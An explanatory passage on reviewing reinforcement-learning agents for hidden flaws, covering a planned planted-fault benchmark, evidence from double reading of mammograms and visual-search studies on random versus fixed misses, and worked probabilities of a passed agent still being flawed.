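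The proposed faults are more varied than hint pixels. In one, an agent collects treasures worth 10 points or 1 point, but its discount factor is set too low, so future rewards count for too little. With the normal setting of 0.99, a large treasure four steps away is worth 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 9.6. With the faulty setting of 0.3, it is worth 10 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.08, less than the 0.3 for a small treasure one step away, so the agent collects the small treasures instead. In other tasks, a temperature sensor reads 5 °C too high, or an agent that learned to control traffic lights in quiet periods has to manage rush hour.

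Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanations will make repairs worse than having no explanation. An explanation might mislead the coding agent by correctly describing a symptom that has nothing to do with the cause. An accurate but irrelevant highlight could mislead inspectors in the same way.

EvalXRL was only a design when the paper appeared in August 2026, with a pilot planned next, and no results seem to have come out since. The first round will include three or four methods, and saliency maps are fourth on the list, so they may be left out.

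The coding agent starts from the premise that something is broken, so even good results wouldn't show how often it would pass a flawed agent or flag a sound one. It can also read the source code and retrain the agent it is examining, which an inspector usually can't do. Rachum's team argues that an explanation that doesn't help a language model is unlikely to help a person. This seems doubtful for pictures, because people and language models may interpret them very differently. The team plans to compare the coding agent's judgements with those of about 12 people.

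### A second inspector

Having two people check each case is a common way to reduce misses. The Dutch breast screening programme does this with every mammogram. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, analysed 99,013 examinations in which neither radiologist knew the other's opinion. If either was suspicious, the woman went for further tests.

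| | First radiologist | Both radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 2,842 |

The second radiologist found another 82 cancers, an increase of 13%, but added 530 false alarms. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first radiologist found.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports a more cautious result from 28,636 women. The radiologists discussed their disagreements or had someone else settle them. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137. The detection rates didn't differ significantly, but the estimated share of cancers found rose significantly, from 87.8% to 94.8%. Double reading added only 44 recalls, apparently because settling disagreements removed many false alarms.

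Testing the agent in a modified game could settle most disagreements between inspectors. If either inspector suspects that the car brakes for billboards, the team can remove the billboards and see whether it still brakes. This also avoids the problem with majority votes on rare flaws. The two inspectors should work separately until both have recorded their suspicions, because otherwise one might adopt the other's harmless explanation.

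### Random misses and fixed misses

How much a second inspector helps depends on why the first one missed the flaw. The second has a good chance of catching a flaw that the first missed through a moment of inattention, but will probably also miss one that is nearly invisible in the clips.

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, measured both kinds of miss by showing people the same displays twice. Participants searched for a letter T among Ls, with the repeated displays mixed in among other displays. Suppose someone misses 10% of the Ts each time. If the misses are random, the person should miss only 10% × 10% = 1% of the Ts both times. If the misses are completely fixed, the person should miss the same 10% both times.

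When the letters were white on a plain grey background, people missed them almost entirely at random. The researchers then used letters of varying brightness on a cloudy background that roughly imitated the texture of a mammogram, and the results fell between the two predictions. People still missed clear letters largely at random, but they were more likely to miss the same faint letters again.

Li and colleagues derived a formula for separating the two. If P₁ and P₂ are the miss rates on the first and second viewing, and B is the share missed both times, then:

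share of fixed misses = (B − P₁ × P₂) ÷ (1 − P₁ − P₂ + B)

The same arithmetic works for two inspectors, except that "fixed" now means both would always miss the flaw. If each inspector misses 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%.

Now suppose that every inspector misses the same 20% of the flaws. To miss 30% overall, each must also miss 12.5% of the remaining 80%, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30. If those additional misses are independent, two inspectors would both miss 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² ≈ 21% of the flaws. Adding a third inspector would lower that only to about 20%, whereas if all misses were independent, three inspectors would jointly miss under 3%.

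The Dutch figures look more like the second case. The two radiologists found 698 cancers, a further check found six more, and another 162 appeared before the next screening. Of these 866 cancers, the first radiologist missed 250 (29%) and both missed 168 (19%). If the second radiologist had missed cancers at the same overall rate, independently of the first, both would have missed only about 72. Putting these figures into the formula gives a fixed share of about 18%.

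This estimate is rough because Coolen and colleagues don't report the second radiologist's overall miss rate, and some of the 162 cancers may not have been visible at screening. Invisible cancers are still a fair comparison, though, because a second inspector also can't find flaws that none of an agent's clips show.

Two inspectors are more useful if they have different blind spots. They could watch different clips, use maps from different methods and start with different lists of candidate flaws. The team can check whether this works by counting how many planted flaws both inspectors miss. With 30 planted flaws, it should expect about three joint misses if the inspectors' blind spots differ and six if they overlap. Those numbers are too close to distinguish in one round of testing, so the team would need to combine several rounds.

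Li's team also tried three ways to help people with the faint letters. Only drawing a box around every letter reduced misses, mainly fixed ones. The boxes slowed people down and probably made them check faint letters they would otherwise have overlooked. The other two methods, a dot that jumped around the screen and a large square that moved across it in a spiral, didn't reduce misses.

Agent review could copy this by outlining every object in the frame, whether or not the saliency map colours it. A pedestrian the agent ignores would then have the same kind of outline as the car in front. Unlike the marks in computer-aided detection, these outlines wouldn't single out any area. Nobody has tried it with agents, and it would work only for objects the program can recognise.

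### What a pass means

A team that knows its inspector's miss rate also needs to know how common flaws are before it can say how likely a passed agent is to be flawed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents are flawed, and that an inspector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The inspector passes 30 flawed agents and 810 sound ones. A passed agent therefore has a 30 ÷ 840 ≈ 3.6% chance of being flawed, compared with 10% before the review.

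The inspector also reports 160 agents as flawed, but only 70 of them are, so more than half of the reports are wrong. This is another reason to test each suspicion before retraining or rejecting an agent.

A second inspector changes these numbers as follows, if the team counts an agent as reported when either inspector reports it and if their false alarms are independent:

| Review | Flawed agents passed | Sound agents reported | Chance that a passed agent is flawed |
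|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| One inspector | 30 | 90 | 3.6% |
| Two inspectors, independent misses | 9 | 171 | 1.2% |
| Two inspectors, 20% of flaws missed by everyone | 21 | 171 | 2.8% |

If no inspector can see some flaws, the second inspector nearly doubles the false alarms but lowers the risk only from 3.6% to 2.8%. The team might do better to spend that time finding new situations to show the first inspector.

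With the same inspector, a passed agent is more likely to be flawed when flaws are common. If half of the agents were flawed, a passed agent would have a 25% chance of being flawed. If only 2% were flawed, the chance would be about 0.7%, although inspectors tend to miss a larger share of rare flaws, which would raise that figure.

Uncertainty about the miss rate also makes it uncertain how many passed agents are flawed. If a team missed 6 of 30 planted flaws, 10% of agents are flawed, and 10% of sound agents are wrongly flagged, the best estimate is that 2.4% of passed agents are flawed. Across the confidence interval for the miss rate, that figure ranges from about 1% to 4.6%. It could be higher still if the planted flaws were easier to find than real ones.

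The record of a passed review should therefore include what the inspectors checked, what they didn't, and how often they miss flaws. For the driving agent, it could note that two inspectors watched 40 clips, 12 of them with pedestrians, and tested the agent with the billboards removed. It could also note that none of the clips showed snow, and that these inspectors recently missed 6 of 30 planted flaws. Anyone who later wants to use the agent on snowy roads would then know that the review didn't cover snow. If developers retrain the agent, the new policy needs its own review.
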